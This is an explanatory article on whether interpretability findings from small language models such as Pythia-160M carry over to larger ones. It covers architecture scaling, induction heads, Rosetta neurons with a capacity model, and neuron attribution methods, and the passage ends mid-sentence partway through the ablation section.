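# How parameter count affects interpretability findings in small language models

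## What is measured, and what changes when a model gets larger

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its output. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and researchers look for the parts of it that a given behaviour depends on. A neighbouring field, training data attribution, traces the behaviour back to the text the model learned from. Much of the research in both fields uses small open models with fewer than a billion parameters, or learned weights. Commercial models are much larger, so it matters whether results from small models also hold in large ones.

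Part of the difficulty is defining the terms. A larger model differs from a smaller one in several ways at once, and a claim that "few" parts or "few" examples matter can refer to different quantities.

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of identically designed layers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding. The vector goes into the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The length of that list is the model's width. After the last layer, a second table, the unembedding, turns the list into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability for that token.

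A layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, usually known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Only the heads move information between positions. Each head $i$ computes a query, a key and a value at every position, compares the query at the current position with the keys up to that point, and adds up the values in proportion to how well their keys match:

$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}\right) V_i$$

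Here $Q_i$, $K_i$ and $V_i$ hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ is the dimension of each query vector. The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own query, key and value weights. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values.

The MLP works on one position at a time. In the notation of Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, it takes the residual stream $h$ and computes

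$$m = \phi\left(W_{\mathrm{in}} h + b_{\mathrm{in}}\right),$$

then adds $W_{\mathrm{out}} m + b_{\mathrm{out}}$ back to the stream. The function $\phi$ is a simple nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately, and each coordinate of $m$ is one neuron. A neuron's input weights determine what makes it active. Its output weights determine what it then adds to the residual stream. Most neurons have no tidy meaning, and the usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more features than it has neurons, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

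Pythia-160M, a model of about 160 million parameters from the research group EleutherAI, has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in total, according to its configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (*pythia-160m / config.json*). The larger Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers of 16,384 neurons, or 524,288 in total, according to its own file on Hugging Face (*pythia-6.9b-v0 / config.json*). The larger model has 42 times the parameters but only 14 times the neurons and 7 times the attention heads (1,024 against 144). Parameter count grows faster than neuron count because each neuron in the larger model has more weights. A neuron has one input weight and one output weight for every coordinate of the residual stream, which makes 1,536 weights in the smaller model and 8,192 in the larger.

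### What a parameter count bundles together

The Pythia models are the best ones for seeing what else changes with size, because Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) built them for such comparisons. They trained all eight sizes on the same text in the same order. Six of the eight are enough to show the pattern.

| Model | Layers | Width | Heads, all layers | Neurons | Parameters in embeddings | Training tokens per parameter |
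|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | 48 | 12,288 | 73% | 4,258 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 144 | 36,864 | 48% | 1,848 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 384 | 98,304 | 25% | 740 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 128 | 131,072 | 20% | 296 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 524,288 | 6% | 44 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 5,120 | 1,440 | 737,280 | 4% | 25 |

The last two columns are calculated from the exact parameter counts and the token total on EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* page. The neuron counts are based on an MLP four times as wide as the residual stream, as specified in both configuration files.

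Depth and width do not always grow at the same rate as models get larger. Pythia-1B is wider than Pythia-410M and more than twice its size, but it has a third as many heads because it has fewer layers and fewer heads per layer. Finding that a behaviour used fewer heads in the 1B model than in the 410M model would therefore be very weak evidence about the effect of size. Other pairs allow a cleaner comparison. For example, Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B both have 32 layers of 32 heads and differ in design mainly in width, 2,560 against 4,096.

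Embeddings make up much of the total parameter count in the smallest models, which distorts comparisons of size. Pythia-70M has 70,426,624 parameters, of which 18,915,328 are outside its embedding tables. Pythia-160M has 162,322,944, of which 85,056,000 are outside them. The larger model is therefore 2.3 times the size of the smaller by total count, but 4.5 times by non-embedding count. Many models use one embedding table for both input and output, but Pythia keeps two, so its vocabulary is counted twice in the total. It does this partly because earlier work suggested that separate tables make interpretability easier. Biderman and colleagues recommend the non-embedding count as the measure of size for most analyses. Model names can also mislead across families. Pythia-160M and Meta's OPT-125M have the same number of non-embedding parameters, and EleutherAI called Pythia-160M "Pythia-125M"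 until January 2023.

Every Pythia model trained on 299,892,736,000 tokens, so the ratio of training tokens to parameters varies by a factor of about 170 across the family. The 70M model passed the 12B model's final ratio of 25 tokens per parameter after roughly 850 of its 143,000 training steps. If these two models differ internally, the cause could be the larger model's capacity or the smaller model's much longer training relative to its size, and a comparison at fixed data cannot separate these explanations. The learning rate also differs across the family, from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the largest.

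Some effects appear only above a certain size. Biderman and colleagues measured how much accuracy on arithmetic problems depends on how often the relevant terms occur in the training text. With four worked examples in the prompt, the accuracy gap on multiplication at the end of training was 8.6 points for the 160M model, 12.8 for the 1B model, 66.0 for the 2.8B model and 75.6 for the 12B model. A researcher who studied only models below 1B parameters would have concluded that frequency hardly matters for multiplication. The gap is probably small in small models because they can barely multiply, which leaves little accuracy for frequency to affect. The same reasoning applies to any task that small models do badly.

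### Attribution, ablation and circuits

Neuron attribution scores each neuron by how much a given output depends on it. With the prompt "The princess lost her crown", one could score every neuron by its effect on the probability of "her" after "lost". A common method multiplies the neuron's activity by the gradient, which is the change in the output per small change in that activity. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) use a version of this method on the same prompt in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They caution that such scores are local, meaning that they hold for one text and, because the network is nonlinear, can misrepresent the effect of a larger change.

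In ablation, researchers switch a component off, or replace its output, and see how the model's behaviour changes. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of all induction heads, the pattern-copying heads described below, to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off an equal number of other heads, picked at random, did little or nothing, so the drop was not just the general effect of removing heads. The largest model may have kept some of its ability because other components contributed to the predictions, or because the criterion for an induction head missed a few.

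A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one behaviour, such as the pair of heads that continues a repeated phrase. Its measured size depends heavily on the test its members must pass. Braun and colleagues found a circuit of 150 pieces of the model's weights for predicting "her" after "lost". They required the prediction to survive even when the discarded pieces were partly turned back on, in the most damaging combination an optimiser could find. When they required only that the retained pieces give the right answer by themselves, they got circuits with far fewer pieces. Those smaller circuits often did the task better than the whole model, with accuracy near 100%, which suggests that they don't describe the model accurately. Braun and colleagues suspect that much of the existing work on circuits has this problem. If they are right, a difference in circuit size between two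 models means little unless both circuits had to pass the same test.

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example, rather than each model component, contributed to a behaviour, for instance which documents most raised the probability of "her" after "The princess lost". The direct method is to change the data and train again. Biderman and colleagues did this for a whole category of text. They retrained models over the last 7% and the last 21% of training with most pronouns switched to feminine forms, and scores on a targeted measure of gender bias went down. Retraining once per document would take too much compute, so attribution methods compute an influence score, which estimates how the behaviour would shift if one example had slightly more weight in training.

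### Induction heads and indirect object identification

Two behaviours come up again and again in this literature, and they make different demands on a model.

An induction head continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, the head raises the probability of B when A appears again. For example, if "The cat sat on the mat" has already occurred, the head promotes "sat on the mat" after the next "The cat". Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, describes the usual mechanism as two heads working together. A previous-token head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before it. At the second A, the induction head attends to a position whose preceding token was A, finds B there, and copies B into the prediction. This mechanism doesn't depend on the phrase having appeared in training, so experimenters often test it on random tokens.

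*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) makes the larger claim that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, in large models as well as tiny ones. In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in its prompt to predict later text, without any change to its weights. The paper also concedes that the original definition of induction heads was vague, a label for behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Counts of induction heads therefore depend on the criteria the researcher uses.

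Induction heads need only two layers, which makes them simple enough for proofs. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a modified transformer is trained on a minimal copying task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace. In the experiments, only 3 of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head, and the time until it appeared grew with the square of the context length. Nobody has results this precise for a full-size language model, and the proof may not hold for one because it relies on the simplified architecture and task.

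In indirect object identification, the model must name the recipient in a sentence that mentions two people. If the sentence opens with Mary and John on a trip to a shop and ends with "John gave a mango to", the right continuation is "Mary". Both names are in the text, so the model has to pick the one that does not belong to the giver rather than just copy a name. Experimenters usually measure success by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive when the model favours the right name. As Venkatesh recounts, Wang and colleagues worked out the circuit in GPT-2 small in 2022 and sorted its heads into name movers, which copy the recipient's name into the prediction; inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the giver; and backup name movers. If a backup takes over when the main head is removed, an experiment that removes heads one at a time will understate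 how much the main head normally does.

### The model families

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in four sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, is the oldest family still in regular use. Much circuit work began with its smallest model. OpenAI published the final weights but not the training text. Meta's OPT runs from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Its training data is not public either, and Biderman and colleagues found fewer than ten intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), for only three of the sizes.

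EleutherAI has published the Pythia models' weights, their training text, tools that reconstruct which text a model saw at each step, and 154 checkpoints for each model. It trained every size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. It also released two models below the main range, with 14M and 31M parameters. According to the copy of EleutherAI's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, both have six layers, like the 70M model, so the three differ mainly in width.

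Qwen2.5, from Alibaba, has open weights but no public training corpus. It uses grouped query attention where Pythia uses multi-head attention. Their data, tokenizers and training recipes also differ, so a comparison of the two does not isolate the effect of attention type. Like Pythia, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Tracing a behaviour to specific training documents requires a family such as Pythia or OLMo, whose data is public, while ablating heads requires only open weights.

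### Why researchers still choose small models

Repeating a training run with a different random seed is more affordable for small models than for large ones. The seed sets a model's random starting weights, among other things. Training Pythia-160M once took 1,030 GPU-hours on A100 graphics processors, compared with 72,300 for Pythia-12B. Biderman and colleagues decided against repeating their runs with different seeds because 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million dollars. EleutherAI has since published *pythia-160m-seed1*, the 160M model trained with another seed.

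Small models are also cheaper to retrain when a finding needs a closer look. Early in training, Pythia-160M goes through a phase in which it does worse than chance on indirect object identification, but the public checkpoints from that stage are 1,000 steps apart, too far to show the phase in detail. For a 2026 study of this phase, the model was retrained for 10,000 steps and saved every 50 steps through the transition. In the resulting checkpoints, available on Hugging Face as *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, performance is lowest at step 2,850. Doing the same with a 12-billion-parameter model would have been very expensive.

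Other methods are so demanding that they are feasible at first only on small models. Braun and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They split its 24 weight matrices into very simple pieces, requiring that any combination of the pieces a given input does not need can be removed without harming the output. Researchers had previously applied the method's forerunner to a single layer of GPT-2 small, so splitting a whole model, even one this small, was an advance.

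The decomposition is far from a complete account of the model. When each piece is switched on only as much as the method rates it as needed, the model predicts text about as well as it did 9% of the way through training. An optimiser given 160 steps can still find combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces that wreck the output. Most pieces of the query and key matrices are also spread over several attention heads, which complicates analyses that count heads.

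An example from Braun and colleagues shows the risk of working at this scale. Two pieces in the second layer together detect "it" followed by a verb like "is", but the detector is crude and links a verb to an "it" in an earlier, unrelated sentence. The researchers do not know whether it is crude because the layer comes too early or because the model is too small.

### Few of what, and out of how many

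Papers on all these subjects describe their findings as sparse, which can mean at least three things. A behaviour can be sparse in components, when a few heads or neurons account for it. It can be sparse in training data, when a small share of the training examples accounts for most of the total positive influence. Influence can also be sparse within an example, when one sentence of a long document has nearly all of it. None of these implies the others. For example, a couple of heads could do all the copying in a model that learned to copy from millions of ordinary repetitive documents.

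How a measurement changes with model size depends partly on whether it is reported as a count or a fraction. Suppose a behaviour used exactly 100 neurons in both Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. The count would be the same, but the fraction would fall from 0.27% of the neurons to 0.02%, making the larger model look 14 times sparser. The count matters to someone inspecting the neurons by hand, while the fraction is a better guide to how specialised the model's parts are.

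The percentage of pieces in use can also depend on the choice of denominator. The Goodfire model uses an average of 205 pieces per token position, which is 2.1% of the 9,972 pieces that are ever active and 0.5% of the 38,912 that were available to the method. Both percentages are calculated correctly, but the first is better because Braun and colleagues found that making more pieces available did not increase the number in use.

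Counts and fractions can move in opposite directions as models get larger. Dravid and colleagues looked for neurons that respond alike in independently trained models, and found that larger models have more of these neurons, but they make up a smaller share of the total.

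## Neurons shared by independently trained models, from 100 million to 30 billion parameters

A neuron in one language model may behave like a neuron in another that started from different random weights. The two neurons can have different indices, because nothing in training ties a neuron's function to its index. Such a match probably reflects the training text rather than an accident of one training run, so an explanation of the neuron in one model should also hold in the other. If most neurons had such matches, the neurons of a small model would be a good guide to those of a large one.

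### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 small trained from different random seeds and, separately, five copies of GPT-2 medium. They ran 100 million tokens from the Pile through each model and recorded every neuron's activity. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activity had the highest Pearson correlation with its own. This correlation is 1 when two neurons' activities rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

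With tens of thousands of candidates, a neuron's best match can have a high correlation even if individual neurons don't represent anything specific. As a baseline, the researchers multiplied each layer's activity by a random matrix, which mixes the neurons together, and searched for the best match among the mixtures. A neuron's excess correlation is its best real correlation minus its best baseline correlation, averaged over the four other copies. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

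In GPT-2 small, 4.16% of neurons passed, compared with 1,253 of 98,304, or about 1.3%, in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that larger models might have fewer universal neurons, but left the question open because they had no larger models trained from several seeds. In the same study, only 1.26% of neurons passed in Pythia-160M, which has exactly as many neurons as GPT-2 small, so something other than size can change the share by a factor of about three.

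The share of neurons counted as universal also depends heavily on the cutoff, and there is no principled reason for choosing 0.5. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tried three cutoffs on GPT-2 small models three-quarters of the way through training. They counted 11.33% of neurons as universal at 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6, so each increase of 0.1 roughly halved the share.

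Most of the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues could explain respond to something simple. Many respond to one word or word fragment. For 18 of the 26 letters, they found a universal neuron that responds most to the letter by itself and next most to tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical form or a topic such as medicine. Universal neurons usually have low activations and occasionally very high ones, as expected of neurons that each detect a single thing.

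Universal neurons also seem to affect a model's predictions more than their small share of the total would lead one to expect. When Nandan and colleagues set all the universal neurons to zero, the model's predictions changed substantially. Setting the non-universal neurons to zero changed the predictions very little, even though these make up about 94% of the total. This second result is surprising and should be replicated before anyone relies on it. Removing universal neurons also did disproportionate damage in the first layer, so those in later layers may matter much less.

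### Matching neurons across model families

*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, 2023) matched neurons between different vision models. In 2026, Dravid and colleagues did the same with language models of about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. They compared models of about the same size from different families, such as Pythia-160M with OPT-125M, or OPT-30B with Qwen2.5-32B. This is a harder test than comparing models that differ only in their random seed, because the training data and design differ too.

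They began by running about 10 million tokens of Pile text through both models. Since each family splits text into tokens differently, they divided the text only at boundaries that both tokenizers share. If one model reads "unhappy" as two tokens and the other reads it as one, the whole word becomes a single position, and the first model's two activity values are replaced by their average. Next, they computed the Pearson correlation between every neuron $u$ in one model and every neuron $v$ in the other:

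$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{m_u(t)-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{m_v(t)-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

Here $m_u(t)$ is the activity of neuron $u$ at position $t$, $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are its mean and standard deviation, and $T$ is the number of positions. The largest models have up to 2 million neurons each, so matching two of them involves trillions of neuron pairs. This took about 24 hours on eight A100 processors.

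Finally, they kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's best match, a rule known as mutual nearest neighbours. If neuron A in Pythia is most similar to neuron B in OPT, but B is more similar to another Pythia neuron, A and B are not kept as a pair. The neurons in the remaining pairs are the Rosetta neurons.

A larger model has more neurons that could match, so the number of matches might grow with size even if the models had learned nothing in common. Dravid and colleagues checked this by matching untrained networks of different sizes, and found very few pairs and no consistent growth with size. In a second check, they used trained models but shuffled the text positions of one, so that they were correlating activity on unrelated pieces of text. Only about 20 to 100 pairs matched, again with no clear trend.

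### How the count grows with size

In trained models, the number of Rosetta neurons $R$ followed a power law in the number of neurons $N$, averaged over the models in the comparison:

$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}$$

The constant $c$ depends on the families. The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 in every language comparison, and the fits had $R^2$ values around 0.99, so the fitted line accounted for about 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the count.

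An exponent below 1 means that the number of Rosetta neurons grows more slowly than the model. When the total number of neurons increases 50-fold, from 40,000 to 2 million, an exponent of 0.6 means that the number of Rosetta neurons rises by a factor of $50^{0.6}$, or about 10, and their share of all neurons falls by a factor of $50^{0.4}$, or about 4.8. With an exponent of 0.5, the number would rise and the share would fall, both by a factor of about 7.

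The high $R^2$ is weaker evidence for the comparison of Pythia and GPT-2, which covered only three sizes, because a straight line will often fit three rising points well. The comparison of Pythia and OPT covered six sizes, over a roughly 20-fold range of neuron counts. No single comparison covered the full range from 40,000 to 2 million neurons, so the example above assumes that one trend holds throughout.

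The slow growth persisted when the method changed. Accepting pairs in which each neuron was among the other's several best matches, not necessarily the best, raised the count but left the exponent in a similar range. Counting only neurons that recurred in three families also gave a power law with an exponent below 1. Dravid and colleagues found similar exponents in several families of vision models, but no clear trend in DINOv3, whose training includes extra constraints on its intermediate representations.

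Dead neurons may explain part of the falling share. These neurons stay inactive on all the text in a test, so they cannot correlate with anything, but they still count towards $N$. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found more of them in larger models. This may affect OPT, whose activation function outputs exactly zero for any negative input. It is a poor explanation for Pythia and GPT-2, which use a smoother function. The comparison between those two also gave an exponent below 1, although it stops at about 1.5 billion parameters.

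Another possible cause is that the larger Pythia models had far less training per parameter. Some of their neurons might have become recognisable matches with more training. The experiments cannot rule this out because they use only finished models.

### What counts as a match

Two neurons can be mutual nearest neighbours, each the other's best match, with a correlation of only 0.2, and they count the same as a pair at 0.9. In a square table of independent random numbers, about half of the rows would have a mutual best match by chance. The shuffled control produced far fewer pairs than that, so real activity does not behave like such a table. But shuffling removes all the shared signal, so the control cannot show how many real matches depend on a weak shared signal.

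A rule that requires a minimum correlation might give a different trend. Gurnee and colleagues classified 4.16% of GPT-2 small's neurons as universal, or about 1,530, compared with 1,253 in GPT-2 medium. The number fell as the model grew, whereas Dravid and colleagues found that the number of Rosetta neurons rises with model size.

Duplicates may explain some of the difference. Gurnee and colleagues found many groups of universal neurons that respond to nearly the same thing, including 105 neurons that respond to the token marking the start of a text. Their method counts each neuron separately, while mutual matching pairs each neuron with only one other. GPT-2 small also had more neurons with similar weights than GPT-2 medium. The growth in shared neurons is well supported for one matching rule but may not hold under other reasonable ones.

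### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain the slow growth with a formal model of superposition. A network has $N$ neurons and represents $A$ features, where $A$ is larger than $N$. A feature is any pattern that is useful for prediction, such as the fact that a text is written in JavaScript. The activity of all the neurons on an input $x$ is a sum of contributions from the features:

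$$h(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{A} g_r\, z_r(x)\, v_r$$

Here $z_r(x)$ measures how strongly feature $r$ is present in the input, $g_r$ is the overall strength of its contribution, and $v_r$ is a vector of length 1 that shows how that contribution is spread across the neurons. At most $N$ directions in an $N$-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, so if there are more than $N$ features, some of their directions must overlap.

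The model gives each feature an isolation score, which measures how cleanly a single neuron captures it. If $W_{jr}$ is the size of feature $r$'s contribution to neuron $j$, the score is

$$s_r=\max_j\;\frac{W_{jr}^2}{\sigma^2+\sum_{k\neq r}W_{jk}^2}$$

The numerator is the variance in the neuron's activity that comes from feature $r$, and the denominator is the variance from everything else, including a fixed amount of noise $\sigma^2$. A score of 3 means three-quarters of the neuron's variance comes from one feature.

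This score affects how closely neurons match across models. If two models isolate the same feature with the same score $s$, and the other features mixed into the two neurons are unrelated, the correlation between the neurons is $s/(1+s)$. A score of 3 gives a correlation of 0.75, while a score of 0.1 gives only 0.09. Cleanly isolated features are therefore more likely to appear as Rosetta neurons.

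The model then treats training as the division of a limited budget. It ranks features by their importance for reducing the model's loss, and assumes that importance falls with rank $r$ as $r^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is greater than 1. Isolating a feature more cleanly helps, but with diminishing returns. If the neuron gives a noisy reading of the feature and the noise follows a bell curve, information theory puts the gain at $\tfrac12\log(1+s_r)$. The budget comes from an assumption that the total variance of the neurons grows no faster than $N$, which limits the sum of the scores to some constant $\kappa$ times $N$. The best division of the budget solves

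$$\max_{s_r\ge 0}\;\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r\le \kappa N$$

At the optimum, a little more budget must be equally valuable for every feature that receives any. The value of a small increase in $s_r$ is $r^{-\beta}/(1+s_r)$. Setting this equal to the same constant for all those features gives

$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1\quad\text{for } r<r_0,$$

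and zero for every feature ranked beyond $r_0$. The cutoff $r_0$ depends on the budget. Replacing the sum of the scores with an integral from 1 to $r_0$ gives

$$\kappa N=\frac{r_0^{\beta}}{\beta-1}-\frac{\beta\, r_0}{\beta-1}+1$$

For a large network, the first term dominates, so $r_0$ grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$. If a feature must score at least $\tau$ to produce a match, the last matching feature has rank $r_0(1+\tau)^{-1/\beta}$, which grows at the same rate. The number of Rosetta neurons therefore grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, which is slower than $N$ because $\beta$ is greater than 1. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to $\beta$ from 2 down to about 1.4.

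For example, if $\beta=2$ and the network becomes 100 times larger, the cutoff moves out by a factor of 10, so there are 10 times as many Rosetta neurons among 100 times as many neurons. A feature that was halfway to the old cutoff had a score of $2^2-1=3$. It is now a twentieth of the way to the new cutoff, so its score rises to $20^2-1=399$. As the network grows, the most important features get much cleaner, while a growing number of minor ones remain mixed together.

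The derivation shows why slow growth is plausible, but it does not predict the exponent. Dravid and colleagues did not measure $\beta$ separately, and any positive exponent below 1 would fit some value of $\beta$. The optimum is also extreme if taken literally, since with $\beta=2$ the most important feature receives about 60% of the budget regardless of network size.

The researchers also tested the theory in a simulation. They generated artificial activity with the predicted isolation scores, ran their matching procedure on it, and recovered the predicted exponents to within about 0.05. This is good evidence that the procedure can detect the pattern when it exists, but not that real training divides capacity this way, because they built the predicted scores into the data.

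### Selectivity and subject matter

A better test of the theory is whether Rosetta neurons in real models become more selective as the models get larger. Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity by comparing each neuron's output weights with the unembedding vector of every token in the vocabulary, then computing the excess kurtosis of these similarities. Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and high when a few values lie far from the rest, so a neuron with a high value strongly promotes or suppresses a few tokens and hardly affects the others. For example, one neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium promotes numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.

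In Pythia, the average kurtosis of Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while the average for the other neurons fell and stayed close to zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same contrast. The matching procedure does not guarantee this result, because it uses only the neurons' activity, while kurtosis is calculated only from their weights.

Even so, kurtosis is only a proxy for whether a neuron has a single meaning. It measures a neuron's direct effect on the prediction, but neurons in early layers often act through later ones. It also cannot detect roles like that of a neuron Gurnee and colleagues describe in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, which changes how confident the prediction is but hardly changes the ranking of possible next tokens. Average kurtosis could also rise because a few neurons became extremely selective, even if most changed little.

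Other measurements are consistent with this. In vision models, Dravid and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron shared a visual feature. In larger models, GPT-5.4 judged that the images shared a feature for a higher proportion of Rosetta neurons and a lower proportion of other neurons. Using its descriptions, it identified which new images would activate a neuron 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee tested how well small sets of neurons in language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters could indicate the presence of more than 100 features. Larger models represented features more sparsely on average, but the trend varied by feature.

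The theory also predicts that larger models will isolate rarer features. To check this, Dravid and colleagues took the 20 passages that most activated each Rosetta neuron and sorted them by type of text. Relative to their share of the text, code and mathematics became more common among these passages as Pythia and Qwen2.5 models got larger, while general prose and conversation became less common. Randomly chosen non-Rosetta neurons showed no such shift. The mathematics result is narrow because that category contained only one source, the exercise collection DM Mathematics. Papers from arXiv, many of which are full of mathematics, were in a different category.

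One experiment shows how specific a Rosetta neuron can be. The researchers picked two neurons from the same layer of Pythia-6.9B, one Rosetta and one non-Rosetta, that both seemed to respond to JavaScript based on their activity on the Pile. For each neuron, they selected the functions that produced the highest average activity in CodeSearchNet, a collection of code in six programming languages. They kept about 16 million tokens, or 6% of the collection, to match the size of its JavaScript portion.

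The measure of success was an F1 score, which combines the proportion of selected functions that were JavaScript with the proportion of JavaScript functions that the search found. The Rosetta neuron scored 0.98, while the non-Rosetta neuron scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection. The non-Rosetta neuron often selected PHP and other web code.

Training on the code selected using the Rosetta neuron worked almost as well as training on the true JavaScript set. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. On unseen JavaScript, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 3.02 after training on the code selected using the Rosetta neuron and 3.01 after training on the true JavaScript set. Its perplexity was 3.23 with code selected using the non-Rosetta neuron and 3.59 with random code.

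The result is striking, but the experiment compares only one neuron of each kind, and the researchers chose both for their response to JavaScript. They did not repeat the search with a neuron from a smaller model. The experiment shows that a model with 6.9 billion parameters can have a very precise JavaScript neuron, but it does not show whether Pythia-160M has one too.

### The typical neuron in a larger model

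Rosetta neurons become more selective in larger models, but most neurons are not Rosetta neurons, so this does not make a larger model easier to read neuron by neuron. Pythia-6.9B has 14 times as many neurons as Pythia-160M. If the number of Rosetta neurons scales with neuron count to the power of 0.6, the larger model should have about five times as many of them, but their share of all neurons should be about a third of what it is in the smaller model. Someone who assumed the share in Pythia-160M also held for Pythia-6.9B would therefore overestimate how much of the larger model these neurons could explain. The typical neuron in the larger model is unshared and, by the kurtosis measure, slightly less selective than the typical neuron in the smaller one.

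Larger models can behave as much alike as smaller ones even when a smaller share of their neurons match. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in their random seed. During training, the predictions became more similar, then less similar. They later became more similar again in larger models, but not in the smallest ones. Larger models may have more in common in combinations of neurons, which one-to-one matching would miss.

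A study of Pythia-160M would also underestimate how selective the best neurons in a larger model are, because Pythia-160M's Rosetta neurons are less selective on average and respond less often to specialised material such as code. The theory predicts that larger models will also dedicate neurons to the features these ones represent, because models isolate the most important features first. But Dravid and colleagues matched only models of similar size, so their experiments do not show whether a given neuron in Pythia-160M has a counterpart in Pythia-6.9B.

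## How many neurons a behaviour depends on

Researchers find which neurons a behaviour depends on by changing neurons and measuring the effect on the output. Matching neurons between models only shows which ones recur. The most detailed recent counts come from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so any comparison with sub-billion models must rely partly on older, less direct measurements.

### Estimating the effect of one neuron

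The exact method is ablation. Take the prompt "The secretaries near the cars", and let $m$ be the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has", which is positive when the model prefers the correct plural verb. A researcher runs the model on this prompt $x$, runs it again with one neuron's activity replaced, and records the change in $m$. A useful replacement is the activity $v(x')$ that the neuron has on a counterfactual prompt $x'$, such as "The secretary near the cars", because the two prompts differ only in the number of the noun:

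$$e_v = m\big(x;\ v \leftarrow v(x')\big) - m(x)$$

Each neuron has to be tested in its own run, so testing all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, would take 458,752 runs for a single prompt.

A first-order estimate is much cheaper. It multiplies the change in the neuron's activity by the gradient of $m$ with respect to that activity:

$$\hat e_v = \big(v(x') - v(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial v}$$

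One backward pass gives this gradient for every neuron. The estimate is exact if $m$ changes in a straight line between the two activities, but it can be badly wrong if $m$ levels off. Suppose $m$ rises by 1 as a neuron's activity goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the activity is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, the replacement lowers $m$ by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero.

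Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient over several points between the two cases. In the example, the gradient is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is one third. Multiplying this by the change of −3 gives −1, the right answer. The method needs one backward pass per point, and usually uses five or ten points.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) got better results with relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one backward pass. RelP treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number, chosen to give the correct output on the given prompt. Models like Llama also need a correction, because a neuron's activity is the product of two quantities that both depend on the MLP's input. If these are $ax$ and $bx$, the activity is $abx^2$. Its gradient is $2abx$, and multiplying that by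 $x$ gives $2abx^2$, twice the true total. RelP halves the gradient at each such product so that the scores sum to the true total.

### Keeping or removing the top neurons

Attribution scores put the neurons in order, but they are only estimates, and they don't show how far down the list a circuit should go. Arora and colleagues therefore took the $k$ highest-scoring neurons as a candidate circuit $C$ and tested it by ablation on the original model. They fixed every neuron outside the circuit at its average activity over a dataset (mean ablation) and measured the average of $m$, written $m(C)$. Then they did the reverse, fixing the neurons in the circuit and leaving the others alone, which gives $m(\overline{C})$. With $m(M)$ for the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with all its neurons fixed, the two scores are

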